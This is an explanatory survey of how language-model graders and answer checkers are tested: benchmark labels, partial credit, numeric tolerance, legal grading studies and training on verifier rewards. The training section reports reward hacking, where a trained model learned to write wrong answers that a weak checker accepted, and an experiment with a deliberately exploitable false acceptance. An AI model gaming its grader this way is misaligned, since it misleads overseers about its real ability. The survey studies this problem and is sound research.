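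The program that compares numbers also systematically accepted some wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, so it would accept a count of 10,001 voters when the reference is 10,000. When Xin changed whole-number answers by one, the program accepted none of the wrong answers below 10,000 and all of those from 10,000 upwards.

Real responses contain these variations in different proportions, so the percentages don't estimate recall in practice. The ranking of checkers can also change. A text-cleaning program did best here, but the checker that mainly compares text did worst in Huang and colleagues' tests, because real responses also differ from the reference in their mathematics.

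### How labels and selection limit the results

The tests differ in who decided what was correct and in how the responses got into the test:

| Test | Labels | Responses included | What the scores can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o, with a sample checked by two people | Ordinary responses to training questions | How many correct answers rules miss in such training |
| VerifyBench | At least two people | Equal numbers of four answer types, half of them correct | Which answer types are hard to check |
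| VerifyBench-Hard | At least two people | Cases that split five models three to two | How checkers handle cases those models dispute |
| SCI-VerifyBench | At least two people with a degree | Disputed real responses and rewritten answers | How checkers compare on difficult scientific answers |
| Principia VerifyBench | Two people who agreed | Disagreements between o3 and Math-Verify | Which of the two to trust when they disagree |
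| Xin | Correct or wrong by construction | Reference answers with deliberate changes | Which forms a program can't handle |

Only Huang and colleagues drew their responses without filtering for difficulty or balancing the answer types, so their recall figures come closest to everyday use. But their labels are the least certain, because they came from GPT-4o, which was only 72.60% accurate on VerifyBench-Hard with Yan and colleagues' prompt. Its labels are therefore probably least reliable for the unusual answers that rules also handle poorly.

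Tests with human labels can miss answers that every checker gets wrong if people label only the cases on which checkers disagree. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) describes a sample that avoids this problem. Its 5,556 responses, all from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, include cases that every rule-based checker accepted, cases that all of them rejected, and cases on which they disagreed, and people labelled all three groups. Anyone who knows how common each group is can estimate overall accuracy by weighting the results as in the formula above. The human labels agreed perfectly on the 200 responses used to test consistency, which the researchers call unusual for a task with ambiguous cases.

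Aggarwal and colleagues dropped 32 of their 200 cases because people disagreed on them. Discarding such cases makes the labels cleaner but also makes the test easier in one respect. In training, a checker has to judge these cases too.

### Newer models on the same tests

GPT-5.4-Mini, the model that AutoVerifier builds on, seems to be the most recent general model with published results on several of these sets. With the official prompt, Zhao and colleagues found it barely more accurate on VerifyBench than gpt-oss-120b had been a year earlier. The next table sets its scores on three other tests beside those of GPT-5, which Zheng and colleagues tested in 2025 with their own prompt:

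| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench-Hard | 90.40% | 90.29% |
| SCI-VerifyBench | 84.92% | 86.76% |
| VerifierBench | 91.80% | 90.77% |

The newer model is a small version and the prompts differ, so the table doesn't show that progress has stopped. But the scores may be close to the highest these labels allow, because about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements Zhao and colleagues examined involved ambiguous cases or problems with the labels.

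The strongest models of late 2026 seem to have no published results on these tests. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed almost perfectly with the labels on the solar-cell questions, but it was comparing numbers and trends under tolerances stated in the prompt. It didn't have to decide whether two equations describe the same curve or whether two codes represent the same molecule.

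## How graders handle partly correct answers

The tests in the previous section label every response correct or wrong. Many responses are partly right, and a grader must either choose one of those labels or give a score in between. The table shows four examples, each marked once under an all-or-nothing rule and once under an invented partial-credit rule.

| Fault | Question | Reference answer | Response | All or nothing | Partial credit |
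|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A part is missing | Solve x³ = 4x | −2, 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 | 2/3 (one third for each solution) |
| The unit is wrong | How far apart are the two spectral lines? | 7.16 mm | 7.16 cm | 0 | 1/2 (half for the number, half for the unit) |
| The answer is underspecified | Where is the Louvre? | Paris, France | France | 0 | 1/2 (half for the country, half for the city) |
| The work is sound but the final answer is wrong | How many positive and negative integers is 12 a multiple of? | 12 | Lists six positive and six negative divisors, then answers 6 | 0 | 2/3 (one third each for the positive divisors, the negative divisors and the total) |

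All-or-nothing marking gives all four responses the same score as a blank page. Partial credit distinguishes between them, but someone has to decide what each part is worth. For instance, half a mark for 7.16 cm is generous because the distance is ten times too large.

### Conventions that rule out partial credit

Most equivalence checkers decide only between "correct" and "incorrect", so they need a rule for partly correct answers. Zheng and colleagues instruct their checkers to mark an answer correct only if every part matches the reference, and to compare only the final answers, ignoring errors in the reasoning. Under these instructions, the response with two of the three solutions fails, and so does the response about the divisors of 12, however good its working is. CompassVerifier has a third label, but it covers only invalid responses, such as refusals.

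The convention for underspecified answers is less clear. The labellers of Zheng and colleagues' test set had to treat two answers as equivalent if each could be transformed into the other. "France" fails this test against "Paris, France" because the city can't be recovered from the country. Yet the prompts for creating alternative wordings of answers list "high boiling point" as a form of 100 °C and "yield > 80%" as a form of 85%. A labeller who applied the rule strictly would have to mark both wrong.

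Zheng and colleagues told the responding models to leave the unit out of \boxed{}. A checker that reads only the box will therefore make the same errors as the programs described earlier that drop units, such as accepting the 7.16 cm in the table. A checker that reads the whole response has a better chance of avoiding them, because the unit may appear in the working.

With such conventions, a checker can be very accurate on a yes/no test without being able to grade partly correct answers.

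### Tolerance as a grading choice

For numbers, the same instructions accept values that are equal "under rounding tolerance", but they don't specify how large the tolerance is. A common rule accepts a response if

|response − reference| ≤ t × |reference|.

If the reference is 7.16 mm, a response of 7.2 mm is off by 0.56% and one of 7 mm by 2.2%. Both fail at a tolerance of 0.1%, only 7.2 mm passes at 1%, and both pass at 5%. The tolerance therefore determines which inexact answers get full marks and which get none.

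The graders described earlier differ widely in how large a numerical difference they allow. One program that Xin tested allowed one part in 10,000, while the solar-cell study allowed 5% for a median. Neither value would suit every question, and Zhao and colleagues note that CompassVerifier's developers left ambiguous numerical thresholds out of yes/no checking. In AutoVerifier, the tolerance is part of a rule card, so the labelled examples that test the card determine how strict the tolerance is.

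A grader could instead lower the score gradually, for example with max(0, 1 − relative error / t). At t = 5%, 7.2 mm would score 0.89 and 7 mm would score 0.55. This removes the sudden drop from full marks to none, but the score still depends on the choice of t.

### A strict grader of legal answers

Long answers make a yes/no verdict harder, because they can omit or add details without being wrong. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collected 876 real questions about Korean fire-safety rules, each with an official answer from the National Fire Agency. GPT-4o graded responses against the official answers, with instructions to give a 1 if the response was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", and a 0 otherwise.

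To check the grader, two of the researchers rated responses that GPT-4o had written itself. They had the official answers and the relevant legal texts, and they agreed closely with each other (kappa of 0.88). The grader's verdict matched theirs in 88.30% of cases. In 10.80% it rejected a response that they accepted, and in 0.90% it accepted one that they rejected. It rejected 15% of the correct responses and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones. A benchmark that relied on its verdicts would have reported an accuracy of 62.1% instead of 72.0%.

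Chae and colleagues suggest that the grader may falsely reject responses that are consistent with the facts but underspecified, where a person would accept them. But when they looked at individual errors, they found that most false rejections occurred when the official answer was short and the response contained more detail.

A response can give too much detail and still be underspecified. In one example, someone asked whether any places on an open-air vehicle ramp don't need fire detectors. The official answer was that the ramp may fall under an exemption for places with outside airflow, and that the fire station could settle the details. GPT-4o's response listed eight exemptions, including that one. The grader rejected the response, but the researchers accepted it. It contains more detail than the official answer, but one could also call it underspecified because it never identifies which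 exemption applies to the ramp.

Graders can also wrongly accept vague responses. For a question about inspections on a military base, the official answer directed the user to the Ministry of National Defense, while the response recommended asking the fire authorities. The grader accepted the response, but the researchers marked it as wrong. Chae and colleagues don't report how many errors of each type there were, so it is unclear how much vague responses contributed to the 10.80%.

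### Matching part by part

If the reference answer has separable parts, a grader can count how many of them appear in the response. Let A be the set of parts in the reference and R the set in the response. Applied to the parts of an answer, recall is the share of A that the response contains, and precision is the share of R that is right. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × |A ∩ R| / (|A| + |R|).

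For the equation x³ = 4x, the response "0 and 2" has a recall of 2/3, a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. A response that lists −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. Grading by recall alone would give the second response full marks and so reward guessing.

*GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score for legal essays. Its benchmark has 81 practice cases for the German state examination in public law, with reference solutions that average 7,080 words. One of its measures divides the number of legal provisions cited in both the essay and the solution by the number cited in either. Average precision was 0.56, but average recall was only 0.16, because a typical essay cited 14.5 provisions and a typical solution cited 52. The essays omitted provisions that were in the solution more often than they cited provisions that were not.

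Ranking 32 models by this count gave nearly the same order as using model graders that read the whole essays (rank correlation 0.94). But a model can cite a provision without applying it well. When the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b the text of the provisions cited in the solutions, it cited 36% of them, up from 15%, but its average essay score rose only from 29.75 to 35.62 out of 100.

### Marking schemes with points

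A marking scheme assigns points to particular facts or steps. A response earns all or none of the points for each item, and its score is the total. The partial-credit rules in the first table are small marking schemes.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested how well models apply rubric items. The graders were three inexpensive language models and two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer rather than text. For chemistry answers from the RiceChem dataset, the graders decided whether each answer contained each point on the question's checklist. They agreed with the teaching assistants' labels on 76% to 81% of items.

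Grading item by item could produce a useful total even when some verdicts are wrong. Suppose a scheme has eight one-point items, a response deserves four of them, and each verdict is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. All eight verdicts will be right only 17% of the time. But a point given wrongly can cancel one withheld wrongly, so the total will be within one point of the correct total 83% of the time. If the errors mostly go in one direction, most of them won't cancel.

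A scheme can also mark the reasoning as a whole. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses the official scale of the Thai bar examination, which combines the final answer with the quality of the reasoning. An answer that reaches the right conclusion gets 0–1 points out of 10 if its reasoning is unusable, 5–6 if it is acceptable and 9–10 if it is very good. An answer with the wrong conclusion but good reasoning gets 2–4.

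A response with sound work and a wrong conclusion therefore scores higher than one with a right conclusion and unusable work. An equivalence checker would reverse that order. On this scale, the response about the divisors of 12 would get at most 4 out of 10, compared with two-thirds under the rule in the first table.

### Distance between expressions

For a single formula, a program can measure how much of it would have to change to match the reference. It represents each formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and numbers and variables at the ends. The distance d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one tree into the other. With n for the number of elements in the reference tree, a simple score for illustration is

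max(0, 1 − d/n).

Suppose the reference is √(2gh), the speed of an object that has fallen from a height h. Its tree has five elements: the square root, the multiplication, 2, g and h. The response √(gh) lacks the 2, so d is 1 and the score is 0.8. The response 2gh lacks the square root and also scores 0.8, although it doesn't have the units of a speed. Equivalent formulas can have different trees, so the program must first convert the reference and the response to a common form.

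*PHYBench* (2025), a physics benchmark, grades formulas with a score of this kind, the expression edit distance score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.40 on it but answered only 36.65% of the questions fully correctly. If fully correct answers score 100, its other answers averaged about 20. The edit-distance score also varied less relative to its size. By the benchmark's own efficiency measure, a test that counted only fully correct answers would need about 2.4 times as many questions to be equally precise.

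Greater precision doesn't make the score a better measure of physics ability. The *PHYBench* paper acknowledges that the score ignores errors in intermediate steps, and suggests adding a check of units or dimensions, which would catch the fault in 2gh.

### Agreement with human examiners

In the Thai study, three examiners and three models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) marked the same 15 answers, each with the question, the official scale and a reference answer. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for several graders and for numerical scores. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the models.

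Most of this difference comes from three answers that reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the decisive section of the law. One examiner treated the omission as fatal, and the other two as a minor fault. For one of these answers, the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points, and the models gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The scale doesn't specify how serious such an omission is. Without these three answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

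High agreement among models doesn't show that their marks are right. The models' marks correlated with an examiner's about as well as another examiner's did, with an average correlation of 0.63 between one model and one examiner and 0.60 between two examiners. But this comparison covers only 15 answers, and Claude wrote three of them.

In a larger group of 26 models, 22 gave the three disputed answers marks close to those of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently agreed with the strict examiner. Some models used very few of the marks available. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5 points. GPT-5.4 Mini noted faults in the reasoning of the disputed answers but still gave them 7.5 or 8 because the conclusion was right. A scale with many levels therefore doesn't guarantee partial credit, because a grader can still give something close to a yes/no verdict.

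No person has marked the essays in the German benchmark, so it can't be used to measure how well graders agree with people. Three open models scored each essay against the reference solution, and their scores for individual essays had pairwise rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.81. They gave the reference solutions a median score of 100 and solutions to a different case a score of 0, but these extremes are easy to recognise.

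Partly correct essays are harder to grade. Zubaer and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 mark 21 of the essays. It ranked them much as the three graders did, with a correlation of 0.85, and gave similar marks to the weakest essays but lower marks to better ones. For each extra 10 points in the graders' median score, Opus's mark rose by only 5.6 on average. It seems to have penalised invented provisions and reversed conclusions more heavily than the graders did.

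Other legal studies do include human marks. Zubaer and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.76 between a model grader and human markers on BenGER, another German benchmark. They also cite DeCE, a method that extracts criteria from the reference answer and scores precision and recall separately. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with expert judgement, compared with 0.35 for a single overall score. This supports marking in parts, at least for legal questions.

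Human marks vary a great deal too. In one study of law exams, many markers graded the same answers on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average. A model that disagrees with one examiner may therefore agree with another.

### Partial credit without a reference answer

A reference-free grader can often check the parts that a response contains, but it has more trouble noticing what is missing. For example, if a response gives 0 and 2 as the solutions of x³ = 4x, the grader can confirm both by substitution. To discover that −2 is missing, it has to solve the equation or know that a cubic can have three solutions. In the terms used above, it can measure precision without solving the question, but it can't measure recall that way. It may do better than an equivalence checker on sound work that ends in a wrong answer, because it reads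 the working, which the checker ignores.

When reference-free graders rate responses on a scale, their scores often bunch near the top, which makes partly correct work hard to distinguish from correct work. Rao and Callison-Burch found the opposite tendency when graders had written criteria but no reference answer. Their tests included seven sets of essays, dialogues and other responses that people had rated on graded scales. On six of the seven, all three language models and one of the two decision models gave lower ratings than people did. The researchers suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention.

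Agreement on these scales was modest, as measured by a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The same four graders' average agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.18 on essays by language learners to 0.53 on one set of dialogue replies. Human raters agreed with one another much better on the essays (0.50). On the other five sets with several raters, the models agreed with the labels about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

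At least two experiments compare graded scores with and without a reference answer. In the Thai study, alpha among the three models fell from 0.77 to 0.47 when Akarajaradwong and colleagues removed the reference answer. It fell to 0.57 when they removed the official scale instead. One answer's mark changed by 3.5 points without the reference. The models became less consistent with one another, but these figures don't measure whether their marks moved further from the examiners' marks.

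*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* compared grading with and without a reference solution on the computer science exams described earlier. Removing the solution moved both models' marks further from the human ones, and Gemini Flash-Lite went from marking too low to marking too high. A grader that also lacked a marking scheme might do worse still.

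## What happens when models are trained or revised on the verdicts

The tests described so far measure how often a grader agrees with the labels on a fixed set of responses. In training, the model's responses change as it learns from the verdicts, so after a few hundred updates the grader may have to judge responses unlike any in the test. A grader that does better on a fixed test therefore may not produce a better model.

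Most training experiments on this question give every grader a reference answer and vary only the grader. The few that compare training with and without a reference mostly use open-ended tasks.

### Better checkers in mathematics training

Huang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR, one of the four mathematics datasets in their recall tests. They used GRPO with eight responses per question. The rewards came from Math-Verify alone in one run and from their hybrid checker in another. In that run, the hybrid checker used a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and no special training as a checker.

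Qwen's average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.0 before training, 55.0 after training with the rules and 57.3 after training with the hybrid checker. The hybrid run took 25.7% more time, but longer training with the rules alone didn't close the gap. The size of the gain is uncertain because more than a third of it came from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 questions, and each score seems to come from a single run.

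The researchers then fine-tuned the small DeepSeek model on about 20,000 assessments that agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts. On responses that Math-Verify had rejected, its average recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But as part of the hybrid checker, it produced a worse model than the untrained version had. The table includes runs on two other question sets and runs with General-Verifier, the small checker described earlier:

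| Source of the reward | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then untrained small model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules, then fine-tuned small model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules, then General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The first two columns give the average over the six mathematics benchmarks, and the last gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The mathematics scores are from the best point in each run, so they don't show what happened afterwards.

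On DeepscaleR, the rewards from the fine-tuned checker rose sharply after about 450 updates. Huang and colleagues tested whether the responses had really improved by regularly having GPT-4o grade new responses to 1,000 of the training questions. The responses were getting worse according to GPT-4o's verdicts, and the training eventually collapsed. Qwen had learned to produce wrong responses that the checker accepted. On the other two question sets, the rewards also diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts.

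### What a fixed test misses

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a kind of response that makes up one in 1,000 of a model's responses. On a fixed test, this error lowers the checker's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. But in training, if the model can't solve a question, a response of this kind may be the only one in its group to receive a reward, so the updated model will write such responses more often. The error can spread this way until it dominates the training.

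In this case, the problem was hard to predict from the fixed tests. On DeepscaleR responses, the hybrids with the untrained and fine-tuned models differed by half a point or less in both precision and recall.

In their review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a grader errs matters less than whether the model can learn to cause the error. In one experiment they cite, a model trained with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions scored 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. In another experiment, on arithmetic tasks, researchers built in a false acceptance that the model could learn to trigger, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without it. Even when the model doesn't exploit errors, a much more accurate grader may improve training only slightly. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify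 on fixed responses, but improved on it by only 0.8 points when used to provide rewards.

Writing a critique may make a checker easier to exploit. When Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives only a verdict, in the hybrid checker, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run. They suggest that a response can influence the verdict by influencing the written critique, so they recommend checkers that give the verdict directly. But xVerify also differs from their fine-tuned checker in size and training data, and General-Verifier gave good results even though it reasons before giving a verdict. The untrained DeepSeek model may have avoided exploitation only because Qwen was too weak to find its errors, so DeepSeek's good result might not hold with a stronger model in Qwen's place.

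### Five graders for one small model

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics questions with five graders, all of which had the reference answers. The graders' accuracy on VerifyBench was 61% for Llama-3.2-3B, 67% for Math-Verify, 81% for Qwen3-1.7B, 92% for Qwen3-4B and 95% for gpt-oss-20b.

The two most accurate graders produced clear gains on three mathematics benchmarks, while less accurate ones could make the model worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, graders with 81% accuracy or lower harm the model, and those with 92% or higher improve it. The experiment included no grader between those two figures.

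The harm at 81% accuracy is a worse result than the theory of random errors predicts, because 81% on a balanced test implies a reward gap J of 0.62, which is clearly positive. Qwen3-1.7B may have made more errors on the training questions than on the test, or its errors there may have been less random. Yan and colleagues attribute the harm to bias in the rewards.

Math-Verify's overall accuracy on VerifyBench is also a poor guide to its usefulness in mathematics training, because multiple-choice and text answers lower it. In Huang and colleagues' runs, training with Math-Verify raised the average score by 14 points. They also started from an untuned base model, which had more room to improve than the instruction-tuned model Yan and colleagues used.

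Wrong references harm training as well. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced correct references with wrong answers from the model being trained. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

### Single scores with and without a reference

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison of the two kinds of grader in training, in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 health questions, with 16 responses per question. GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 1 to 10, and the score was the reward. They then tested the trained models on 1,000 other questions from the same benchmark, HealthBench, which grades responses against criteria written by physicians.

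| What the grader saw besides the question and response | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |

Adding the reference raised the score by 7.8 points. Training the model to imitate expert answers gave only 20.4%, so in this experiment references were more useful for grading than for imitation.

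The result without a reference may have been weak because reference-free scores bunch near the top of the scale, and GRPO learns nothing when all 16 scores are equal. *RAR^2* (2026) similarly argues that a verdict on a criterion is useful in training only if it stays the same when the grader repeats it and differs between better and worse responses. Its method runs the grader several times and drops criteria with unreliable verdicts, which improved results on three benchmarks.

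A grader without a reference can recover much of the loss by using written criteria. In related runs by Gunjal and colleagues, criteria that GPT-4o-mini wrote without a reference led to a score of 32.7%, slightly above the 31.7% for grading with a reference and no criteria. However, the test favours this approach because HealthBench also grades by criteria. GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models in the main experiments, so a model that had learned to suit its preferences would score well even if its medical advice had not improved as much.

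In mathematics, a model can train without an answer key by using its own most common answer as the reference. Gupta and Joshi report that this can help on small question sets but eventually fails in long runs on large ones. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 updates, while the average reward kept rising. In another experiment, providing correct answers to a fifth of the questions prevented such a collapse, but only when the researchers selected those questions instead of choosing them at random.

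### A model that judges its own responses

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* tests references on open-ended instructions, with a model that acts as its own judge. The judge compares two responses at a time, so the results are only indirect evidence about single grading. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B in two stages:

1. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference response to each of 60,000 instructions, and the smaller model learned to imitate these responses.
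2. The resulting model wrote five new responses to each instruction and judged all ten possible pairs. The researchers kept the best and worst responses, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other.

In the second stage, the model judged the pairs with or without the DeepSeek-V3 response beside them. The researchers also tried ROUGE, a simple formula that scores a response by how many words and word pairs it shares with the reference. In the two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another model compares the trained model's responses with GPT-4's.

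| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Imitation, then ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Imitation, then self-judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, then self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

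Judging with references raised scores by 2.3 to 5.6 points over judging without them, although the confidence intervals overlap on Arena-Hard. ROUGE did worse than judging without references in every column, so a reference helps only a little if the method of comparison is crude.

The model that judged without references had already learned from them in the first stage. The experiment therefore shows what references add when they are reused for judging, but it can't show how a model would do with no references at all. The two judging prompts also differed in their instructions.

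Judging with references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini raised Llama's AlpacaEval score by 1.8 points but its Arena-Hard score by 16.6. With the DeepSeek-V3 references, Llama and Qwen both gained substantially on coding and mathematics, but Qwen gained less on creative tasks.

### Revising a response after feedback

A grader's critique can also help a model revise a response, without any training. In October 2026, Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Two open models wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 constraints in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported faults in each response, the model that wrote it revised it once, and the program checked the revision.

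In one condition, the judge saw the response but not the instruction. After the models revised using its feedback, the share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers simply told the models to revise, the share rose to 87%, and when they supplied an accurate list of the failed constraints, it rose to 90%.

This judge wasn't told what the task was, so it had less information than an ordinary reference-free grader. Its feedback led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. Before the revision, the judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 as failures, and the models broke the other 146 while making other changes. In a test on 300 of the responses, the share of constraints met fell with each round, from 85.1% at the start to 68.3% after three rounds.

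On the same 300 responses, the researchers also showed the judge the user's request with the constraints removed. This imitates a system whose requirements are in separate instructions that the judge can't see. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points.

Kumar and colleagues ran similar experiments on factual questions from HaluEval and on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The next table arranges their results by what the judge saw, with the share of constraints met or answers correct after one revision:

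| Feedback | IFEval | HaluEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge saw the response only | 70% | – | 85% |
| Judge saw the task and response (ordinary reference-free grading) | 88% | 73% | 86% |
| Judge also saw a passage with the facts | – | 78% | – |
| No judge, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| True report of failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, ordinary reference-free feedback did little better than a plain request to revise, and on HaluEval it did about the same. On GSM8K, the plain request led the model to change many correct answers. The feedback did much better there, but it still didn't improve on the original responses.

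A different judge gave better results on GSM8K. Feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw the problem and the solution, raised accuracy by 5.7 points, while the true report from the answer key raised it by only 3.0. That report identified wrong answers but didn't locate the mistakes, so a useful critique can help more than a correct verdict alone. Kumar and colleagues didn't test a judge that saw the reference answer while writing its critique, which might have combined the two advantages.
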